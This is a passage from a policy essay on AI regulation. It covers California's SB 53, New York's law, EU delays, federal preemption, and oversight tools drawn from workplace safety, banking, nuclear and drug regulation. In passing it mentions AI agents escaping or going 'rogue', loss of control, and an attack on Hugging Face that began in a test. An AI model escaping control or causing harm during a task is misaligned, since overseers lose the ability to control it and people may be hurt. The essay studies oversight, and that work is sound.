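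Newsom agreed in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. He also thought a law aimed only at large, expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, said the bill would have stifled innovation, and 165 companies and organisations had registered their opposition.

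A governor could hold Newsom's objections without being lobbied, but those objections don't explain the late cuts to SB 53. After the veto, Newsom commissioned the expert report by Bommasani and colleagues, which recommended outside verification. Early drafts of SB 53 therefore included audits. They also included fines of up to $10 million and a duty to report stolen weights even if the theft hurt nobody. All three provisions were cut in the last weeks before the vote. One late change made the bill stricter by lowering the number of casualties that defines a catastrophe from 100 to 50.

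A spokesman for Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic provided technical help, and Wiener held talks with TechNet, an industry group. But Wiener's office couldn't say who had asked for which edit, and the legislature declined to release documents about its contacts with the industry, so outsiders can't trace a particular deletion to any company.

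New York's negotiations left a clearer record. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the whole bill with a near copy of SB 53. Legislators won back the 72-hour deadline and gained a new state office to oversee AI, but lost the ban on releasing unsafe models and most of the fines. Andrew Gounardes, one of the sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office had insisted on California's approach.

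The industry spent heavily during these talks. Leading the Future, a campaign group funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among others, had more than $100 million. It donated to Hochul's re-election campaign and attacked the bill's other sponsor, Alex Bores. But Bores also co-hosted an event with AI experts that raised nearly $250,000 for Hochul's campaign while the bill was on her desk, so donations alone can't explain her decision. Copying California also has the practical advantage that companies face one set of rules instead of two. OpenAI called the combination of the two states "a big step in the right direction", according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

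AI companies have been better at weakening bills than at stopping them. Anthropic was the only major developer to publicly support SB 53, yet the bill passed the California Assembly by 57 votes to 7. The audits that California deleted became law in Illinois ten months later, in a bill that passed with broad support, as Edinger (2026) reports in *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*. Narrowing SB 53 didn't stop California's attorney general from suing OpenAI under an older law.

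### What did Europe postpone?

The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026 through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. The amendment postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. It left the main duties of frontier developers in place and added a ban on apps that digitally undress people.

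A year earlier, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause that would also have covered general-purpose models. The companies got a delay for high-risk systems but not for general-purpose models. The European Commission had its own reason to delay the high-risk rules, because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. This suggests that the companies' lobbying worked best when officials already had grounds to do what they asked.

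### Can Washington override the state laws?

Companies that dislike state laws can also ask the federal government to override them, which is called preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) reports that House Republican leaders considered trying again in November 2025 through the yearly defence bill.

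President Trump then acted without Congress. His executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission argued in a proposed policy statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

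Federal pressure may work even if EPIC is right about the law. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026 with a weaker law, which mostly requires companies to notify people, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original and before any court had ruled. But Governor Jared Polis had expressed reservations about the original when he signed it in 2024, so the lawsuits may only have hastened a change he already wanted.

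The main bill in Congress comes from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model persuaded her to support federal legislation, according to LawAI, a legal research group. The bill's June draft would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. More than 200 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, demanded that Congress remove the ban, as Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports.

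The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Franklin introduced in July, would require independent audits and incident reports across the country, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But it would also stop states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. If the federal rules proved too weak, no state could fill the gap as Illinois did after California dropped its audits.

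In November Trahan proposed to solve this with "floor preemption", under which state laws that protect people more than the federal law would survive. Courts may find it hard to decide which laws qualify. If a state required reports within a day but imposed tiny fines, a court would have to weigh the faster reports against the weaker penalty. By early December, Congress had passed no law overriding the states' AI rules, and the question will pass to a Democratic House in January.

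### American trade pressure on the EU

Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 lets the US government impose tariffs on countries whose policies burden American business. In July 2026, members of Congress urged Trump to use it against the EU's Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). Days later, the European Commission fined Google €890 million, and Trump announced a Section 301 investigation (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*).

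Such tariffs could hurt European exporters outside the technology industry most, even though they have nothing to do with the dispute, according to Yan Guangpu, a trade specialist quoted by 冯 (2026) in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*. A carmaker that might lose American customers over Google's fine then has a reason to ask its own government for gentler enforcement.

The threats haven't stopped enforcement. The Commission fined Google despite the warning from Congress, and the AI Office sent its first information requests a month after Trump's threat. Trade pressure could still have reduced the fine. The Digital Markets Act allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, which for Google's parent company would be more than €30 billion. Google's fine was less than 3% of that maximum. The Commission may have decided the breach deserved no more. Nobody outside the Commission can tell how much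 the tariff threat mattered, or whether officials have quietly dropped other cases.

### When courts accept procedures as proof

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman studied what happened after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work. The Act gave little detail on what employers had to do, so they created anti-discrimination policies, equal opportunity offices and internal complaint procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these measures as protection against lawsuits. Some of the measures helped workers, but an employer could also have a complaints office that nearly always sided with managers.

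In a 2011 study, Edelman and her colleagues analysed 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly inferred from the existence of such procedures that the employer hadn't discriminated, without asking whether the procedures worked. Judges did this most when the workers had little power and when the case depended on something a judge couldn't observe directly.

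The Supreme Court gave internal procedures more weight in 1998. It held that an employer could defend itself against some claims of harassment by a supervisor if it had taken reasonable care to prevent harassment and the worker had unreasonably failed to use its complaint system. The rule encourages employers to create such systems, but a worker who stays silent because she expects retaliation may lose her case. Edelman called the general process "legal endogeneity", meaning that the organisations a law governs help decide what counts as obeying it.

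Some internal procedures work. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly (2006) followed 708 American workplaces over three decades. Diversity training did little to increase the share of women and black people in management, but companies achieved more when they made a particular person or committee responsible for the result.

The legal scholar Ari Waldman applied Edelman's theory to privacy in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). He interviewed people in the technology industry and described companies that used privacy policies, training and impact assessments to document their compliance while their engineers designed products with little attention to privacy. Compliance staff often treated the law as a way to protect the company from regulators and gave less thought to protecting users. Facebook's first privacy order fits this account, because an assessor approved the company's privacy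 programme during the Cambridge Analytica leak.

Interviews can't show how common this is, and other interviews led to a more hopeful conclusion. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed privacy officers in five countries for *Privacy on the Ground* (2015). In the United States and Germany, many had real influence over business decisions, partly because active regulators made colleagues take the officers seriously.

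AI laws rely on the same kinds of documents, and judges will struggle to tell whether a safety test was good enough, which is one of the conditions under which Edelman found the most deference. A court could also give weight to an Illinois audit report that a developer has "substantially complied", even though the developer wrote many of the standards. In 2025, OpenAI asked California to treat any company that followed certain federal or international frameworks as complying with the state's rules. This would have written deference into the law before any case reached a judge.

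But no court has yet accepted a safety framework as proof of safe conduct. A state attorney general also has far more power than the workers in Edelman's cases, and can hire experts to challenge the paperwork.

### Why did prosecutors settle with large banks?

A government may hesitate to punish a company it depends on, even when it has clear evidence of a crime. In 2012 the British bank HSBC admitted that its weak controls had let drug traffickers launder at least $881 million through its American business. It paid $1.9 billion under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file charges but drop them if the company meets certain conditions. HSBC had to improve its controls and accept an outside monitor for five years.

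A 2016 report by Republican staff in the House of Representatives found that the Justice Department's money-laundering specialists had recommended prosecuting HSBC. Senior officials overruled them after British authorities warned that charges could endanger the financial system. If convicted, HSBC could have lost its licence to operate in the United States, and customers and other banks might have withdrawn their money before a trial began. Attorney General Eric Holder told the Senate in 2013 that when banks become very large, "it does become difficult for us to prosecute them", though he later said that no bank was too big to jail.

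Prosecutors also remembered Arthur Andersen. The audit firm had about 28,000 American employees when the government charged it over Enron in 2002, and it collapsed within months. The Supreme Court overturned its conviction in 2005.

The fear was probably exaggerated. Gabriel Markoff (2013) examined publicly traded companies convicted between 2001 and 2010 and found none that had failed because of their conviction. Andersen was unusual because its business depended on its reputation for honesty, and clients were already leaving. In 2014 and 2015, Credit Suisse, BNP Paribas, JPMorgan and Citigroup's parent banking unit pleaded guilty to crimes and stayed in business, helped by regulators who let them keep important licences. Governments could therefore punish a large bank if they planned for the consequences.

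### Do governments depend on AI companies in the same way?

Governments have begun to rely on AI developers for defence and security. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Governments' economic stake in the industry is larger. California's Little Hoover Commission, a state watchdog, reported that the industry could add more than $400 billion to the state's economy by 2030. President Trump credits AI investment for the strength of the national economy.

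A criminal charge against a bank could start a panic, whereas an AI company's models keep running after it pays a fine. Dependence on AI companies should therefore discourage governments mostly from using their strongest powers, such as ordering a company to withdraw a model that hospitals or the army use every day. That matters because orders and bans have changed technology companies' conduct more than fines have.

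A government can also switch AI suppliers more easily than it can replace a large bank, because several developers sell similar models. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to lift its limits on military use. The order gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out, which suggests that the Pentagon depended on them, but not enough to prevent the order. But the dispute was over what the government could do with the models, so it offers little evidence of whether officials would give up a useful supplier to enforce a safety rule.

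The US government's experience with Microsoft is less encouraging. In 2023 Chinese hackers broke into the email accounts of senior American officials through Microsoft's systems. A government review board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. Federal agencies kept buying its products because they could hardly work without them. But public criticism had some effect, since Microsoft promised reforms and tied part of its executives' pay to security.

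California has more to gain from the AI industry than any other state, yet its attorney general sued OpenAI. If dependence on AI companies restrains enforcement, the effect will probably be strongest in national governments, which need the models for defence, and in cases where an order would interrupt services people use.

### Which rules help the companies they regulate?

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that weak regulation can be as harmful as none. It warns that a federal law could require basic disclosures and stop states from doing more, giving official approval to companies' existing practices. It prefers testing before release, limits on data collection, stronger competition law and firm bans on the worst uses of AI.

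The history of tobacco regulation gives this argument some support, since a mild federal warning-label requirement blocked stronger action by the states. But a weak law does such damage mainly when it prevents a stronger one or gives companies a defence in court. SB 53 has so far done neither. Illinois went beyond it within a year, and even OpenAI has asked California to strengthen it. The argument is much stronger against the FRONTIER Act's original limits on state laws.

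Free-market critics say instead that rules protect large companies, which can afford lawyers and auditors, from smaller competitors that can't. When Illinois's governor signed the state's AI law, critics said it "picks winners" (Reed, 2026, *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, ‘picks winners’*).

The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, provides the best test of this argument. *Privacy and Market Concentration*, the study of 27,000 websites, measured concentration with an index, the sum of the squares of companies' market shares. If four companies hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market, the index is 3,000. If the smallest leaves and the others divide its share in proportion to their size, the index rises 19%, to about 3,580. The study found that the index for web technology suppliers rose 17% in the week after the GDPR took effect, because websites were more likely to drop small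 suppliers than Google or Facebook. The overall increase had disappeared by the end of 2018.

Christian Peukert and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern across more than 110,000 websites. Google lost business after the GDPR, but its competitors lost more, so it ended up with a larger share of a smaller market. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and found that the law drove out about a third of them, while the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the apps that left may have been intrusive or hardly used, but the fall in new ones hurt competition.

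These studies support the complaint about privacy law, but they apply less well to the American AI laws. The GDPR covers companies of all sizes, while most duties under the state AI laws fall only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. New York's original bill would have based its threshold on spending on computing power instead, so it could have covered well-funded start-ups with few sales. Critics of the industry regard the revenue threshold as a loophole, but it also protects new competitors from the costs of compliance.

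The audit would be a small expense for any developer above the revenue threshold, but large companies may still benefit if business customers prefer a supplier with an impressive audit report, much as websites kept Google and dropped its smaller rivals.

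## Which forms of oversight have worked better, and would they suit AI?

Fines, audit reports and lawsuits usually come after an AI company has made its decision. Governments that oversee factories, banks, nuclear plants and drug makers also use tools that work earlier or produce better information. They send inspectors at random, pay employees who expose wrongdoing, make executives personally responsible, keep officials inside the company, or forbid an activity until a regulator has approved it.

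### Random inspections

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency picked some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency had not picked. The inspected workplaces then had 9.4% fewer injuries, and the cost of their injury claims fell by 26%.

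Levine (2012) told Congress that the improvement lasted at least five years, and estimated that one inspection saved very roughly $230,000 in medical costs and lost earnings. The inspected companies were no more likely to close or cut jobs, but the sales estimate was too imprecise to rule out an 8% fall.

The researchers counted injuries from insurance claims because employers' own logs can be misleading. Inspectors often make an employer keep better records, so the logs may show more injuries even as the workplace gets safer. A regulator that judged AI developers by the number of incidents they reported would have the same problem, because a developer that started looking properly for escaped agents would report more of them.

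The Department of Labor rates the study's evidence as moderate because the researchers didn't know which companies the agency had selected from and had to choose the comparison group themselves. But *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) found almost the same effect in a federal programme that allocated some inspections at random. Each inspection reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years.

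Random inspections achieved much less in Gujarat than in California, probably because Gujarat's regulator seldom punished ordinary violations. California's inspectors can fine employers for them and order repairs.

The main weakness of inspections is their limited reach. The American workplace regulator, OSHA, is responsible for about 8 million workplaces and has the resources to visit less than 1% of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). Reported injuries are a poor guide to which workplaces it should visit. The Regulatory Review's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (2013) explains that relying on them sends inspectors to many companies that follow the rules, and away from companies that hide injuries or have dangers that haven't yet hurt anyone.

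Frontier developers are so few that inspectors could visit all of them, choosing at random when to come and what to check. Suppose a developer's safety framework contains 20 promises that an inspector can verify, and inspectors check five of them at random every quarter. They would have a 25% chance of checking the shortened biology test from the earlier example in any one quarter and a 68% chance within a year, as long as the company had to keep the logs.

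Inspectors would need a legal right to enter the premises and read those logs. SB 53 gives nobody that right. The EU's AI Office can evaluate a model, but the AI Act allows this only when documents are inadequate or there is a possible systemic risk, so the power is poorly suited to routine surprise visits.

### Paying and protecting employees who speak up

An employee may already know what an inspector would have to search for. Under the US False Claims Act, someone who knows that a company has cheated the government can sue on the government's behalf and usually keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in securities cases where the penalties exceed $1 million.

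In a 2010 study of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies, Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees had exposed 17% of them, more than either auditors or the SEC. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. The False Claims Act, which rewards whistleblowers, often applies in health care because the government pays many of the bills. Health care may differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that rewards matter. Without a reward, employees had reason to stay silent, since 82% of those whose names became public lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities changed significantly.

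Whistleblower rewards may also deter fraud. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) estimated that the SEC's reward scheme reduced accounting fraud by 12% to 22%. They compared companies newly exposed to rewards by the scheme with companies already exposed to them under state laws.

Tips help only if someone competent follows them up. The financial analyst Harry Markopolos warned the SEC several times from 2000 onwards that Bernard Madoff's investment returns were impossible, but the fraud continued until it collapsed in 2008. Rewards also attract worthless tips. In its 2024 financial year the SEC received almost 25,000 tips, more than half of them from two people.

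SB 53 protects some whistleblowers but doesn't reward them. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and forbids developers to punish them for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An older California law protects other employees who report illegal conduct, but an engineer outside the safety team who reports a danger that breaks no law may have no protection. The outside biologists in the example, who would be the best witnesses to the shortened test, aren't employees.

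The AI Office opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025, and since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. This should help staff in Europe. An engineer in San Francisco can use the channel too, but European law is unlikely to protect them from being fired in California.

Rewards would work only alongside larger fines. A single maximum fine under SB 53 is exactly $1 million, too small to qualify under the SEC's rule. Even if it did, a 30% reward would be $300,000, and an AI researcher could risk far more than that in salary and shares. The same percentage of the $900 million EU fine in the earlier example would be $270 million.

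### Making executives answer personally

After Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required a company's chief executive and finance chief to certify its accounts. Anyone who wilfully signs a false certificate faces up to 20 years in prison. Executives who must sign can't easily claim ignorance, and they have a reason to question subordinates before signing.

There is little good evidence on whether this reduced fraud, because the Act changed many other rules at the same time. Utpal Bhattacharya and colleagues (2007) found that investors hardly reacted when large companies first certified their accounts in 2002.

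The first chief executive tried for false certification was Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth, which had overstated its profits by billions of dollars. All five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, but a jury acquitted Scrushy in 2005. Still, the certification rule seems to have pressured one of those finance chiefs, Weston Smith. He resisted signing the certificate in August 2002, gave in, and went to prosecutors the following March.

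Britain has applied a broader system to bank managers since 2016. The regulator must approve each senior manager, and a written statement sets out what that person is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can penalise the manager if it proves the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. In a 2020 review by the Bank of England's supervisory arm, more than nine in ten banks and insurers said the system had improved behaviour. But they were answering their own regulator, and penalties on individuals have been rare.

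One of those penalties resembles what might happen at an AI company. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed and locked many of them out of their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022, and the next year fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure the main supplier was ready. An AI company's head of research could similarly have to show what they did to check a sandbox before a dangerous test.

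A law could require a named executive at an AI company to certify before each release that the promised tests had taken place. It could also make the executive forfeit any bonus for a release that broke the rules. In the earlier example, an executive with a $5 million bonus bore only $900,000 of the company's fine, so losing the bonus would leave the executive worse off for breaking the rules. The law would also have to bar the company from compensating the executive for the loss.

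SB 53 and the EU's rules for general-purpose models impose fines on companies. The White House accord includes only a mild duty for directors. Stan reports that each of the six companies will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027. A stricter personal duty could also encourage paperwork, because an executive who must prove "reasonable steps" will want a document for every step.

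### Inspectors who stay

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at commercial power plants since the late 1970s, usually at least two at each site. The inspectors can go almost anywhere without notice, and they move to another plant after a few years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. Bank examiners supervise the largest American banks similarly, with teams that follow one bank all year.

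The better evidence comes from banking. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser (2020) used the fact that each regional Federal Reserve Bank pays most attention to the largest banks in its district. A bank might get close supervision in one district, while a bank of the same size gets much less in a district with bigger banks. The closely supervised banks made less risky loans, had steadier profits and grew just as fast.

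In 1983 the office that supervised savings banks in several southern states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its supervisory staff stayed behind. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche (2021) similarly found that the savings banks in its district then took more risks and failed more often than others.

Supervisors can also see a problem and fail to act. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 after customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, its supervisors had 31 open findings against the bank, about three times as many as at similar banks, but hadn't forced it to fix the problems quickly enough.

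Something similar happened at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the steel lid of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. Government inspectors had been on site throughout. The Commission had considered ordering an early shutdown to look for cracks, but let the plant run for several more weeks. Its inspector general found that the cost to the owner had strongly influenced that decision.

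Permanent inspectors at an AI company could learn that managers had shortened a test while there was still time to extend it. Placing six inspectors at each of six developers would take 36 people, almost as many as the AI Office's whole safety team. The inspectors would also need the power to stop a test or a release. Without it, they could identify problems accurately but be unable to get them fixed, as happened with Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors.

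### Permission before release

In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans. Congress responded by requiring drug makers to show that a new product was safe before selling it. The rule prevented harm in the early 1960s, when Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve thalidomide. The drug caused severe birth defects in around 10,000 babies worldwide, but few in the United States.

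In 1962 Congress also began to require proof that drugs worked. The economist Sam Peltzman (1973) found that the number of new drugs fell by more than half afterwards. Some of the missing drugs were probably useless, but patients waited longer for good ones.

Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated the harm from slow drug approval by studying a 1992 law that let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. Faster approval saved an estimated 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that later proved unsafe caused the loss of at most 56,000. So the earlier delays had probably killed more people than the extra caution had saved, although patients who died waiting for a drug were much harder to notice than the victims of a bad one.

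Approval doesn't prevent all harm either. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

Shavell's tests favour rules set in advance for rare catastrophes, and requiring approval before release is the strictest such rule. But AI has no agreed pass mark for severe risks, whereas a drug regulator can compare patients who took a medicine with patients who didn't. Speed is also a difficulty, since the FDA usually aims to review a new drug in about ten months, and OpenAI went from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra in less time.

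A rule about releases would also come too late for some dangers. To prevent an accident like the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test, a regulator would have to approve risky tests and internal use as well.

### Why a mild warning needs a severe threat

A regulator can combine these tools. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed arranging them in an "enforcement pyramid". The regulator starts at the wide base, with advice and persuasion. If a company resists, the regulator moves up to a warning letter, then a fine, then criminal charges, and finally suspends or cancels the company's licence. It moves back down when the company cooperates.

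Most cases should end with a mild step, such as a warning letter, because companies know that severe penalties can follow. Suppose fixing a problem costs $5 million, and a company that ignores a warning letter has a one-in-ten chance of eventually facing an order that costs it $200 million. Ignoring the letter then costs $20 million on average, so the company fixes the problem. If the most severe penalty were a $1 million fine, ignoring the letter would be cheaper than fixing the problem, even if the fine were certain.

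Regulators also need sanctions short of closing a company. A regulator that can only close a company will rarely dare to do it, and the company knows this. Prosecutors had a similar problem with HSBC.

Today's AI rules fill the pyramid very unevenly:

| Level | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Code of Practice and informal talks | Published safety frameworks | Voluntary pledges |
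| Demand for information | Yes, with fines for refusing | Required reports only | No |
| Order to fix a problem | Yes | No, only through other laws | No |
| Fine | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
| Taking a model off the market | Yes | No | No |

The EU has every level, but it has so far used only the lowest two.

Ayres and Braithwaite also described "enforced self-regulation", in which a company writes its own safety rules and the state enforces them. SB 53 looks much like this, and CSIS sees an emerging consensus on safety frameworks across American states and other countries. But SB 53 left out two checks from the original design. A regulator had to approve the company's rules first, and the company's compliance director had to tell the regulator whenever managers overruled a safety recommendation.

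Evidence for the complete theory is limited because regulators rarely follow all its steps. The polluters that Shimshack and Ward studied fit it well, since they became more careful after seeing the regulator fine someone else.

### The proposals in Congress

Several American bills would add the missing upper levels. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators had discussed giving AI companies a legal duty to design against catastrophic risks. They had also discussed letting the government block unsafe models, though its decisions could be challenged in federal court. The negotiators disagreed over who should test the models. The talks had stalled by late September, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

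Members of Congress have since proposed stronger bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The table also includes the Schatz–Warner bill from September.

| Proposal | Who would check the models | Power over release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Licensed private organisations | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |
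| Schatz–Warner bill | A permanent federal safety board | Companies must share new models with the government before release |
| MONITOR Act | Private verification organisations | Every advanced model needs approval |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them |

#### Licensed private regulators

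Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed the idea behind the FRONTIER Act in 2019. Governments would set safety goals and license private regulators to meet them. AI companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have given companies certified by such bodies some protection from lawsuits.

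The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have a Commerce Department official license and oversee the private organisations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Developers would have to report stolen model weights or loss of control even if nobody was hurt, so the law would have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

The most serious objection is that private regulators might compete by being lenient, as credit rating agencies did. The government could cancel a lenient regulator's licence, but an official would first have to discover the leniency by re-checking some of the regulator's work, as happened in Gujarat's reformed audits.

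Industry has a different complaint. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes criticism of an earlier draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing rules. The bill's supporters reply that its main duties apply only to companies that spend heavily on AI research, which exempts smaller ones (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). *Congress moves at tech pace* puts the threshold for the annual audit at $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, plus $50 million in revenue. These limits address the burden on start-ups, but large developers would still have to trust the auditors with their secrets.

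#### A federal safety board

Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner want a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department that would set enforceable standards. Companies that broke them would pay up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). That is a small sum for a large company. A developer that gained $200 million from a single violation could continue it for 800 days before the penalties equaled the gain.

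A board inside a government department may also give in to pressure from the president. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) says that staff at CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, have been reporting informally to a White House office, an arrangement that has raised concerns about the centre's independence. Fixed terms for board members and a duty to publish their findings would offer some protection.

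Schatz argues that AI agents are already causing harm and that companies shouldn't regulate themselves (Grube, 2026, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*). This is a good argument for some public authority, but it doesn't address the worry about political control.

#### Licensing models

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would bring AI oversight closest to the system for medicines. It follows a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would have made developers submit powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes.

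The strongest objection to licensing is delay. If a review took six months, users would go that long without any benefits of a safe model, and American developers might fall behind foreign ones. Supporters reply that a licence would cover only the most advanced models. Congress could also set a deadline for decisions, though Daniel Carpenter and colleagues (2008) found that drugs the FDA approved just before a review deadline had more safety problems later.

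The SAFE AI Act deals better with accidents before release, because its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally. It would also let the government limit how fast developers increase their models' abilities. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills they compare, but object that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, which partly answers that objection.

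A separate bipartisan bill would also create emergency powers, letting the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model (Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026)). Such an order belongs at the top of the pyramid. Officials would probably hesitate to use it for anything short of a disaster, so a developer that cut a biology test to three days would have little reason to fear it.
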